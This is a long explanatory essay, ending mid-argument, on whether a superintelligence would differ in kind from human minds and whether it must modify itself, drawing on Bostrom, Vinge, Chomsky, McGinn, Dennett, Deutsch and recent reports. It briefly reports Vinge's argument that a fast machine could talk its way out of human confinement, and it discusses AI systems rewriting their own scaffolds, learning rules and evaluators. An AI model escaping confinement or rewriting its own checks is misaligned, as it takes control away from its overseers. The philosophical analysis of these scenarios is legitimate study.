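# Whether superintelligence would differ in kind from human intelligence, and whether it must modify itself

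## What the two questions ask

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds humans in almost all fields of thought. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that could design machines better than themselves. Two claims about such a system have recurred since. One is that its mind would differ from a human mind in kind, not just in speed or size. The other is that a system must be able to modify itself to reach superintelligence.

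*Superintelligence*, a 2009 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that shares its title with his later book, briefly addresses both questions. Bostrom wrote that machines might have better architectures and learning algorithms than brains, and that these "qualitative" advantages might matter more than extra speed or memory. He also described a "seed AI", an easily modifiable program that creates a smarter version of itself, which then repeats the step. He treated this as one type of scenario rather than a requirement.

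"Different in kind" has at least four meanings, and "modify itself" can mean anything from taking notes to building a new machine.

### Superintelligence and AGI

The usual definition comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, which *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025) quotes at length. A mind of any sort counts as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters to people. Bostrom leaves open how it would be built and whether it would be conscious. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi, far surpass people at their games but can do nothing else, so they count only as narrow or "domain-specific" superintelligences.

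Erler and Müller say that writers typically explain superintelligence as more of the same general intelligence that humans have. This fits Bostrom's definition, which concerns how well a system performs. It doesn't require self-modification or a different kind of mind, so neither claim is true by definition.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar for superintelligence. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence must beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough guide, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010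 because people with enough time and modern tools could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. Without that limit, the bar would rise as human technology improved.

A system that outperformed every individual human at nearly everything but did worse than a large laboratory would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but not DeepMind's. In this report, "superintelligence" has Bostrom's meaning unless a source defines it as outperforming groups.

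Genewein and colleagues also treat intelligence as a continuum. They take their bearings from the Legg–Hutter score, which adds up an agent's success over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over the tasks, V is the total reward the agent can expect in a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. This measure expresses the difference between any two agents as an amount on a single scale. But one agent can outscore another either by doing the same tasks better or by doing tasks the other cannot do at all, and the total score does not distinguish the two cases. So the single scale is not evidence against a difference in kind.

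### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book defines three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, compares them to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

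The forms of superintelligence suit different work. A collective does well only on jobs that split into parts its workers can do in parallel, and the workers must spend some of their effort communicating. Bostrom holds that any of the forms could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things, even if only indirectly.

Quality superintelligence is the form that bears on the first claim, and its definition leans on the word "qualitatively" without saying what the word means. Authors fill it in differently. The reading-group guide glosses it as the power to carry out intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice". In his 2009 essay Bostrom used "qualitative" for architecture and learning algorithms, which is a point about how a mind works and not about what it can do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI with a permanent offline copy of Wikipedia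 could be qualitatively superintelligent, because it would have all human knowledge directly to hand. That seems a stretch: a person with a good library has the same facts, only more slowly. (Bostrom's case that quality superintelligence is possible, which leans on a comparison with other animals, is a separate matter.)

### Four meanings of "different in kind"

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these meanings, so the four terms here are working labels and not any author's doctrine.

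Two minds show a *difference in reach* if one can do something that the other could never do, even with unlimited time and external memory. For example, a thermostat could never play chess, however much time and paper it had, because it has no way to use the paper.

A *difference in practice* is weaker. It means that one mind can do something the other could do only with time or resources it will never have. For example, a person with a pencil could do each step of the arithmetic that computers use to forecast tomorrow's weather, but there are so many steps that the forecast would be finished long after tomorrow.

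A *difference in workings* is a difference in how systems reach a result, and systems that differ in this way can still reach the same one. A taxi driver and a satellite navigation system, for example, may choose the same streets across a city, although their architectures, representations and procedures have little in common. The driver draws on years of remembered journeys, while the device compares the lengths of paths on a stored map.

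Finally, there is a *difference in comprehensibility*, where one mind cannot understand the other's results even after patient explanation. A vet can explain a rabies vaccination to a dog's owner in a few minutes but could never explain it to the dog.

A difference in workings is the easiest to establish but the least interesting, since almost any computer program differs from a brain in this way. A difference in reach is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that no amount of time or paper would let a human do the same. The difference in practice causes the most confusion, because speed alone can produce it. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person will finish work that no person could finish in a lifetime. If this counts as a difference in kind, one hardly needs to argue for the first claim, since a system that outdoes ten thousand experts over a decade is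 doing what no individual will ever do. Someone who uses "in kind" to mean something other than "much faster" or "much bigger" has to argue for one of the other three differences.

### How developers train and run a language model

"Modify itself" is ambiguous partly because current AI systems have several separable parts. In the standard recipe that Genewein and colleagues describe, developers first train a large transformer, a type of neural network, to predict human-written text. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Developers then train the network further on instructions and on tasks where the procedure rewards success. Over the last year, these later rounds have started to use as much computation as the first stage, or more. Developers then freeze the weights. Conversations with users don't change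 them, although the model can use more computation on a hard problem, look things up and operate tools.

Developers build an agent, which can pursue a task over many steps, by surrounding a model with a scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the scaffold's parts as prompts (standing instructions), memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold is ordinary code and text, so a model that can write code can also rewrite its own scaffold.

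### What a system can change

Reworking a draft answer is not self-modification if nothing carries over after the episode. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this kind of revision "local improvement". Five kinds of lasting change differ enough to need separate names.

| What changes | How | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The system stores notes, facts or past cases and consults them later | Weights, code and learning rule |
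| Weights | The system trains its own network, for instance on data it has generated | Usually the learning rule and the architecture |
| Scaffold | The system rewrites the prompts, tools or control code around the model | Weights |
| Learning rule or evaluator | The system rewrites the procedure that produces its updates, or the test that decides which ones to keep | Possibly nothing |
| Successor | The system designs and builds a new, separate system | The original system, entirely |

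Ren and colleagues write an agent's weights at time t as θ(t) and its scaffold, in which they include memory, as Σ(t). Self-improvement is an update that the system itself triggers, from θ(t) to θ(t+1) or from Σ(t) to Σ(t+1). Changes to the weights tend to be slower, more stable and harder to undo than changes to the scaffold.

By this definition, an agent that saves a useful note and does better next time has improved itself. The historical part of the same survey is stricter. Ren and colleagues decline to call Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program fully self-improving because its learning algorithm never changed, although feedback made it play better. Either usage is defensible, but an argument that switches between them will be flawed. A fixed program, whose code never changes, can still learn a great deal if its stored data can grow.

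*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns against treating frozen weights as proof that a coding agent's abilities have stopped growing, since each rewrite of the scaffold may bring new programs within reach. Growth levels off when rewrites stop adding to the programs the agent can reach. The paper also assumes that any given set of weights has a best achievable quality, V*(W), that no scaffold can exceed. If so, unlimited improvement would require new weights or a new architecture. The assumption is plausible, but nobody knows how high this ceiling is for a given model.

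Successor design is hard to classify as self-modification, because a system that builds a better system has not changed itself, any more than a teacher changes by training a better teacher. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by using the "self" in "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round better. The loop can run through any row of the table. A system can also modify itself without a loop, for instance by rewriting its prompt only once. Papers disagree on how much more the term should require. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and use the revised version from then on, including for further improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement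 in Physical AI* (2026) reserves the term for cases where the system also revises the mechanism that produces the improvements. On this view, a robot that learns to grasp more objects has gained a skill, but recursion starts only when it gets better at learning to grasp. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) has the loosest definition of the three, allowing any iterative process by which a system raises its own future performance.

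In its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic instead defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. Genewein and colleagues, who count any process in which AI helps AI research, think weak loops are arguably already running, citing AI-assisted chip design and the automatic tuning of training settings. The two claims do not conflict, because they use the same term for different things.

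Whether a superintelligence *must* modify itself also depends on what counts as self-modification. If writing to memory counts, the claim is close to trivial, because it is hard to see how anything could do ten years' worth of research without keeping notes. If only changes to weights, code or learning rule count, the claim is substantial and may well be false. It is also unclear whether the system has to change itself to become superintelligent, or only has to be able to change itself once it is. An AI that can do expert programming could presumably edit a copy of its own code if someone gave it access, but we would learn little from that about how it became so capable.

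### Why one answer does not settle the other

Each cell of the table below describes an imagined superintelligence. Here, "different in kind" means different in how comprehensible it is, and "modifies itself" means the system rewrites its own weights or code.

| | Modifies itself | Does not modify itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Different in kind** | A program that revises its own learning rule for years and arrives at concepts no human can learn | A model that acquires such concepts in one huge training run, after which its developers freeze it for good |
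| **Not different in kind** | A digital copy of a human brain that edits its code only to run faster and on more machines | Millions of frozen copies of a human-level model, each much faster than a person, organised like a research institute |

Researchers have taken the cases in the lower row seriously. Bostrom's 2009 essay describes how engineers might scan a brain slice by slice and run the result on a computer. On the frozen copies, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster AGIs would together amount to superintelligence, even by their high standard and even if no single copy exceeded human level.

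The entries would change if "different in kind" meant something else. If it meant working differently from a human brain, unmodified brain copies would have to replace the frozen models at lower right, because a language model already works differently from a brain. If it meant doing things that people can't do in practice, the lower row would be empty, since every superintelligence does things that people will never have the time to do. Even then, the second question would stay open, because the upper row would have one system in each column. Being able to imagine a system is not evidence that anyone could build it.

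The two questions would be linked if people could design only minds they understand, since a mind beyond human understanding would then have to make itself. That premise needs a defence, because the weights of present-day models are set by a training procedure rather than by hand, and developers often cannot say what individual weights do.

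## Philosophical arguments about minds beyond human understanding

Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so the case that its mind would differ in kind rests mostly on analogies with dogs, with children, and with people who lack some ordinary ability. Different authors supply different parts of it. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A mind can lack abilities that no amount of extra speed, and no number of copies, would give it.
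2. Such abilities depend on particular machinery in the brain, and humans probably don't have all the useful machinery there could be.
3. So there are truths that no mind built like a human one can understand.
4. An artificial mind could have the missing machinery.

Conclusion: a superintelligence could understand things that no human could ever understand.

The conclusion is only about what could happen. Even if every premise is true, some superintelligences, such as a sped-up copy of a human brain, might have only machinery that people also have.

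### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two ways for a machine to surpass people. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" is something more, though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what. To show that minds can differ in more than speed, he asked whether a dog's mind, run extremely fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". Presumably it would not. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

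Vinge's dog example makes a good case for the first premise. The dog has plenty of time and still makes no progress, because its mind has the wrong structure. But the example doesn't show that humans are in the dog's position. People in the year 1000 had much the same brains as people today, but no calculus, germ theory or quantum mechanics. Their descendants developed these by writing things down and teaching them to their children, which dogs cannot do. The comparison holds only if a thousand years of human thought would bring us no closer to a superintelligence's insights, and Vinge gives no separate reason to believe that.

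Vinge also thought that even weak superhumanity could be dangerous, because speed alone would be enough for such a machine to escape human confinement. He argued that a prisoner whose guards thought a million times more slowly than he did would, after some years of his own time, find a way to talk himself out.

### Bostrom's argument for quality superintelligence

Bostrom offers more support for the second premise, the one about missing machinery. In *Forms of Superintelligence*, the third chapter of his 2014 book, he begins with other animals, which lack complex structured language and can plan and reason abstractly only in very limited ways. He argues that neither speed nor numbers can fully explain this. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their heads than humans do. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the distinctively human abilities, while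 ants in large, orderly societies do not, and neither do chimpanzees after intensive training. Bostrom infers that much of the difference lies in the architecture of the human brain. He then explains quality superintelligence by proportion: its quality is at least as far above that of human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. (A later section looks at what experiments with apes say about this gap.)

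Bostrom's other evidence comes from people with congenital amusia, who can't hum or recognise a simple tune yet may do normally at most other things. A human mind must therefore contain specialised circuits as well as general processing power. This leads Bostrom to the idea of possible talents that no human has. A system might have some of these talents and gain enormously from them, even with no more computing power than a human brain. He writes that people would become superintelligent if they acquired a new set of circuits as useful as the ones for language.

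It's plausible that the human set of talents is incomplete, since there was no evolutionary reason for people to have every talent that would help with physics or philosophy. But the amusia example also shows how much a person can do without the relevant circuit. Someone with amusia can read a score, measure notes with an electronic tuner, and work out on paper whether two tunes are the same. They work more slowly and don't experience hearing the tune, but they can still reach the answer. An animal without language can't get around its limits this way, because people need language to learn about scores and tuners. The argument therefore depends on whether the talents people lack are like an ear for music, which they can work around, or like language, which they couldn't. Bostrom gives no example of the second kind, and perhaps nobody could, since a person who lacked such a talent might be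 unable to describe it.

Bostrom is fairly cautious about what each form of superintelligence could do. He separates a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it can do by first building another sort of mind. Speed, collective and quality superintelligence could each eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is equal. Present-day humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build any form of superintelligence. On direct reach, he suggests that quality superintelligence would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", since it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the other forms.

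Even if humans could, by building machines, achieve everything a superintelligence could, they might understand far less of it. A person who builds a machine, asks it a question and copies down the reply has the answer, but may have no idea why it is right.

Bostrom can describe the problems that would need a quality superintelligence only in general terms. They would have many interdependent parts and no steps that could be verified separately, so a group couldn't divide them up. They might also require new ways of representing things that are too deep or complicated for people to discover or use effectively. He suggests that some artistic creation, some strategy and perhaps some scientific breakthroughs are like this. He also speculates that philosophy has progressed so slowly because the human cortex is unsuited to it.

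One of Bostrom's examples is Marcel Proust, who wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced its equal. Even if he is right, those writers could still read the novel. The example shows that many ordinary minds may fail to produce what one exceptional mind can, but it doesn't show that they would fail to understand it.

Numbers and quality are also harder to separate than the example suggests. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with Earth's technology but a million times its population. If one Newton or Einstein is born for every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He counts this as a collective superintelligence, and says that if its inhabitants became integrated enough, they could become a single mind and a quality superintelligence. In that case, better connections between human-level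 parts could be enough to produce a difference in quality. It's not obvious that the numbers would help as much as he assumes, though. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader objected that the world has at least a thousand times as many trained composers as it had in Mozart's day, but not a thousand Mozarts. The reader argued that this is because a field can recognise only so much work, however many geniuses it contains.

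### Cognitive closure

The idea that some truths are beyond human understanding is older than the debate about AI. Since the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky has distinguished between problems, which people have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which are as obscure now as when people first raised them. He thinks some mysteries may be permanent. Children learn human languages quickly because their minds are prepared for languages with a certain structure, and the same preparation would make a language with a very different structure hard or impossible to learn. If people's ability to form scientific theories is also a biological endowment, it should have limits for the same reason. Rats, for example, can learn many mazes but never one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction.

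The philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property, and this is now the usual term. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He reasoned that introspection reveals people's experiences but not their brains, and that nothing they find by observing the brain as an object in space could explain an experience. He saw no other way for people to form the concept they would need. He insisted that the property is natural, and that one kind of mind may be able to grasp a property that another cannot.

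In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued against the idea that reality extends no further than what humans can conceive. He considered people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like them, relativity would still be true, but nobody would be able to conceive of it. Nagel then asked why there couldn't be beings who are to ordinary adults what adults are to these people.

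Nagel's argument is convincing, because it would be an odd coincidence if one species could understand every truth. But it shows only that truths closed to human minds may exist, and doesn't identify one. McGinn does identify one, but his argument gives little reason to expect that a superintelligence would do better. An AI that learned about brains by observing them would seem to face the same obstacle as a human neuroscientist, unless it had some further way of forming concepts.

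In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett criticized the comparison between the limits of human and animal understanding. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, but humans do understand questions about free will and consciousness, and they can follow an unlimited number of new sentences. Dennett reasoned that among all possible books written in short, grammatical English sentences, one must contain the best short statement of the solution to the problem of free will. He saw no good reason to think that people could read every sentence of that book and yet be unable to understand it.

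One reply to Dennett is that a person can understand every sentence in a book without understanding the book, just as one can check each line of a proof without seeing why it works. Another is that a person can understand a question without being able to follow its answer, as when a nine-year-old asks what gravity is. Dennett's argument also applies only to questions that people can ask. If some questions are as far beyond humans as electrons are beyond monkeys, nobody will be baffled by them or have any evidence that they exist. This protects the closure thesis from refutation but also makes it very hard to support.

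In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply to McGinn by distinguishing two meanings of "understanding". It can mean an intuitive grasp of how something works, or an accurate representation of it, such as a set of equations. No one can picture a curved four-dimensional spacetime, but physicists can describe it and calculate with it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's arguments concern only the intuitive grasp, so it doesn't follow that people could never represent the truth. In a later paper with Taner Edis, they add that pessimists have considered only the unaided brain, whereas scientists think with notation, instruments and colleagues, without which nobody could do quantum mechanics.

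This seems right, and it weakens the third premise considerably. If humans can use tools without limit, the limits of the unaided brain don't determine what humanity can eventually represent. Whether humans with tools can represent everything that any machine can is close to a question about computation, which the physicist David Deutsch's argument from universality addresses in the next section. A more modest claim survives, which is that a superintelligence might see at a glance what people can only write down and calculate with.

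### The view that the "super" lies in the equipment

On a deflationary view, "super-equipped intelligence" would be a better term than "superintelligence". People who predict minds with thoughts humans could never have cite faster chips, bigger memories and the ability to make copies. Defenders of the deflationary view argue that these advantages don't support that prediction, because an AI with better hardware would carry out the same mental operations as a person, only faster and on a larger scale.

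This argument is a fair criticism of imprecise talk, but it does not prove on its own that no higher kind of mind is possible. Its defenders have offered two further claims.

One claim is that there are exactly eight modes of intelligence. On this account, intelligence is the ability to resolve conflicts and gaps under constraint. The constraints concern resources, information or structure, and a mind can respond to them by reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring or reorganising. The eight modes are supposed to follow from working through these possibilities. Once a mind has all eight in good order, the argument goes, more computing power can only make it faster and broader. But three kinds of constraint and four responses would give twelve combinations, so the count of eight depends on a further argument about which ones to leave out.

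Even if the number is right, it is unclear where dogs fit in. If dogs have all eight modes, then the difference between dogs and people is also a difference in equipment, and a superintelligence could be as far above people as people are above dogs without needing a ninth. If dogs have fewer than eight, then a mind can lack a mode entirely, which raises the question of how humans can tell that they have the complete set. The defenders answer that they can't conceive of a ninth mode and that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in one, but Nagel's nine-year-olds could say the same about relativity.

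Inferring anything about ability from a short list of basic operations is also problematic. Programmers can write any program by combining steps in sequence, choices between steps, and loops, but it doesn't follow that all programs are of one kind in any interesting sense. A program's abilities depend on how its author combines these operations.

The other claim is that any real result can be explained. On this view, an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so an AI output that could not be explained to people even in principle would be noise, not intelligence. The premise generalises from experts and learners who are both human and have similar brains. The conclusion is false, because a result can work without being understood, as a rabies vaccine does for a dog. People can also often check that a result is correct without understanding it. For example,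 a proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step of a proof mechanically. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI, many of them formalised in Lean. Nobody has shown that any of these proofs is beyond human explanation, but a proof that was would still be valid.

The claim also depends on what counts as "enough time." An explanation that takes five hundred years to follow can be understood in principle, but nobody will ever finish it. The claim may therefore hold only for people with unlimited time. Researchers have begun to test how well people actually learn concepts from machines, in experiments with chess players.

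### What the digital advantages could support

The deflationary view is strongest when applied to the advantages people list. Genewein and colleagues give six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. The second column below gives this report's own judgement of the sense of "different in kind" that each could support.

| Advantage | What it could support |
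|---|---|
| Faster input and output: a language model can take in several books in seconds | A difference in practice, and perhaps in workings |
| Faster internal processing, by running steps sooner or more of them at once | A difference in practice |
| Larger working memory and more memorised material | A difference in practice, and perhaps in comprehensibility |
| Independence from any one computer: a system can move to better hardware, possibly while running | A difference in workings |
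| Perfect copying, of memories as well as code, with the option to pause and restore | Differences in practice and in workings |
| Direct sharing of experience, including the raw signals from which copies learn | Differences in practice and in workings, and perhaps in comprehensibility |

Processing speed is the simplest case. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with microprocessors, which run at about two billion cycles a second. A copy of a human brain running a million times faster than the original could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, but it would be the same work that the original would have done in a thousand years.

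An AI that could copy itself and move between computers would live very differently from a person, but this doesn't imply that it would have thoughts people couldn't follow. It could survive the loss of its hardware, or train one copy as a specialist and then run thousands of copies of that specialist for as long as there was demand.

Humans can hold only about four or five items in working memory at once. Bostrom suggests that a mind with more room might intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people can handle only by laborious calculation. Vlerick and Boudry draw the same distinction between intuitive grasp and calculation. Working on paper can make up for a small working memory when the aim is to get the answer, but it may not give a person a sense of the whole. If some ideas have thirty parts that make sense only together, a person might verify them without ever understanding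 them. It is unclear how many such ideas there are. People often get round the limit by learning to treat several things as one, as a chess player does with a familiar arrangement of pieces.

Sharing experience could have a similar effect. A million copies of a system could each learn from different events and then average the adjustments to their weights. The resulting system might have concepts drawn from more experience than any person could have. A person with enough paper could do the same averaging by hand, but would not learn the concepts that way.

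None of the six supports a difference in reach, because they are advantages in time, memory and numbers, which a person with unlimited time and paper could match. The best philosophical case for a difference in reach is still Bostrom's conjecture about missing talents, which concerns how a mind is organised rather than how much hardware it has.

More bandwidth may not be an advantage in every respect. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that humans think as they do because they communicate so slowly. People take in and give out very little information compared with what their brains process, so they have to build deep models of the world and of one another, and to talk in compressed abstractions. A machine that can exchange data about as fast as it computes may not need such abstractions, and may never form them or may form very different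 ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models some command of human abstractions, though they don't know whether that is enough. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, draws a stronger conclusion from the same idea. If emotional intelligence comes from limited communication, it may be impossible to reproduce without reproducing the limit, and then no single system could outdo people in every respect. It is far from certain that emotional intelligence does come from limited communication, and even if it does, a system might learn to imitate the results of that limit without being under it.

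### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

The argument so far has ranked minds as higher or lower, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks is the basic mistake. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. No one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI to bring hundreds of new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman. He compares this to flight, where engineers took inspiration from birds but ended up with propellers on fixed wings, a way of flying that doesn't occur in nature.

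Kelly accepts that AI would work differently from human minds, and even regards this as its main benefit, but he rejects the idea that any one system will be above us. Yet a system could be above us even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. A runner who beats another at every distance is the better runner, however we weigh a marathon against a sprint. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works the same way, since it requires much better performance than ours in virtually every field of interest.

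Kelly also addresses this point directly, arguing that engineers always face trade-offs, so nothing can be the best at everything. Machines as a class can outdo people at any physical task, but after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. His comparison is fair and gives some grounds for doubt. But trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain that has to fit inside a skull. A system with far more resources could include a specialist for each job. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, which would make machines as a class the right comparison.

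He also asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum. That would be surprising, because human brains had to run on very little energy and fit through a birth canal, and computers have neither restriction.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a different worry in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a later part of the same reading-group guide. He notes that Bostrom credits humanity's power to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity, though the much larger increase over the whole earlier course of animal evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant compared to a mouse. An elephant has an enormously bigger brain than a mouse, but elephants have not built cities or wiped out mice. Analogies with animals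 can therefore support either expectation, depending on which pair one picks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they reply to this family of objections, naming a paper by Davis as an example. They grant that intelligence is not a single quantity, that progress can run into bottlenecks, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they say all of this was also true of animals, and there is still a clear qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that another such gap could open between AI and humans.

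The reply succeeds against the view that a large gap is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions. It doesn't show that a gap will open, and is meant to show only that one could. Davis's elephant is still a problem for anyone arguing that a gap will probably open. The reply also leaves "qualitative" undefined, so it is unclear whether people would be unable to understand the AI's results or only unable to keep up with it.

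### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on the objection that intelligence has many dimensions to describe what AI is like. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the countless possible goals and environments. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula could give a very different number.

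The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use, is meant to avoid this by weighting tasks by simplicity. But a task's simplicity depends partly on the programming language used to describe it. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant in the limit, and accept that it may matter in practice. They also expect actual systems to have jagged profiles, well above people at some tasks and below them at others, so the two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

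Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A system that behaves as people do, but produces that behavior by different means, is outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. They think a dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and that AI is stranger than either.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best evidence is about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet a classifier gives it an absurd label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, although critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without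 showing that people are stupid. The experiments are good evidence that classifiers work differently from human minds, and they show that a system can base its answers on patterns people don't perceive. They don't show that people couldn't understand those patterns, since researchers managed to isolate and study them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict from this account that people will probably keep some strengths as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. They therefore consider a system that is far above humans in some areas and below them in others much more likely than one that surpasses them at virtually everything. This prediction is less well supported than the rest of their paper. A different architecture gives good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but the AI could still be better than humans in every area. Some of their examples are also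 old. They quote the philosopher Susan Schneider on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 that struggled with tasks like counting, but the failings of early chatbots are weak evidence about the limits of a superintelligence.

An AI's strangeness is separate from its superiority. An AI could be so strange that nobody understood how it worked, yet fall short of superintelligence because people remained better at several things that matter to them. A sped-up copy of a human brain would think in an entirely familiar way and might still outdo everyone alive.

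## What the theory of computation says about a difference in kind

Vlerick and Boudry argued that notation and instruments take people well beyond what an unaided brain can represent. The theory of computation supports the stronger claim that a person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out any calculation that any computer can. If a superintelligence is a computer program, it can't calculate anything that person couldn't. People still disagree about how much of thinking counts as calculation, and whether an ability that needs unlimited time is worth much.

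### Universal machines

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works like a clerk following rules on paper. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. A typical rule is "in state A, on reading a 1, write a 0, move one square right and switch to state B". Two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If the head reads a stroke, it moves right, and if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops.

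Turing then showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. A machine's rule table is a string of symbols, so it can be written on the tape. A universal machine follows its own rules to look up another machine's rules on the tape and carry them out. With the right tape, it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can, without changing its own rules. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their finite memory.

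According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute everything that anyone could work out by a definite procedure. Nobody can prove this, because it connects a mathematical definition to an informal idea. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends a physical version of the thesis, that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine can't. He reasons that quantum mechanics seems to govern everything, that quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and that ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though sometimes exponentially more slowly. On this view, a superintelligent machine's only computational advantage would be needing less time or memory for some computations.

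Anyone who can read a rule, make a mark and keep their place can also run any program by following a rule table, given enough paper and time. An ant can't, even if its nervous system could in principle serve as a universal computer, because nobody can teach it to follow the table. Some people conclude that no further difference in kind is possible, because a higher mind could not run any program that a person can't.

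A person can in principle compute anything a chip can, but would take enormously longer. Suppose a machine reaches an answer in 10^15 elementary steps, which a single high-end AI chip can do in about a second. A person doing one step a second would need about 32 million years, roughly a hundred times as long as our species has existed. If the steps could all be done at once, eight billion people could share them and finish in about a day and a half. But if each step needs the result of the one before, extra people don't help.

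### Deutsch's argument that humans are universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, draws a much bolder conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). An online discussion thread, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, reproduces the main passages. Deutsch is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no automation could supply, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch thinks amounts to believing in the supernatural. He concludes that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He also guesses that every true AI will be a person in the same sense, able to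 explain things in general.

The first half of the dilemma is sound, given unlimited time. The second half assumes that whatever is explicable at all is explicable to humans, which is the very point at issue. It may seem that universality fills the gap, by an argument like this:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including any mind.
2. A person with enough paper and time can do whatever a universal computer can.
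3. So a person could carry out every step of any mind's thinking.
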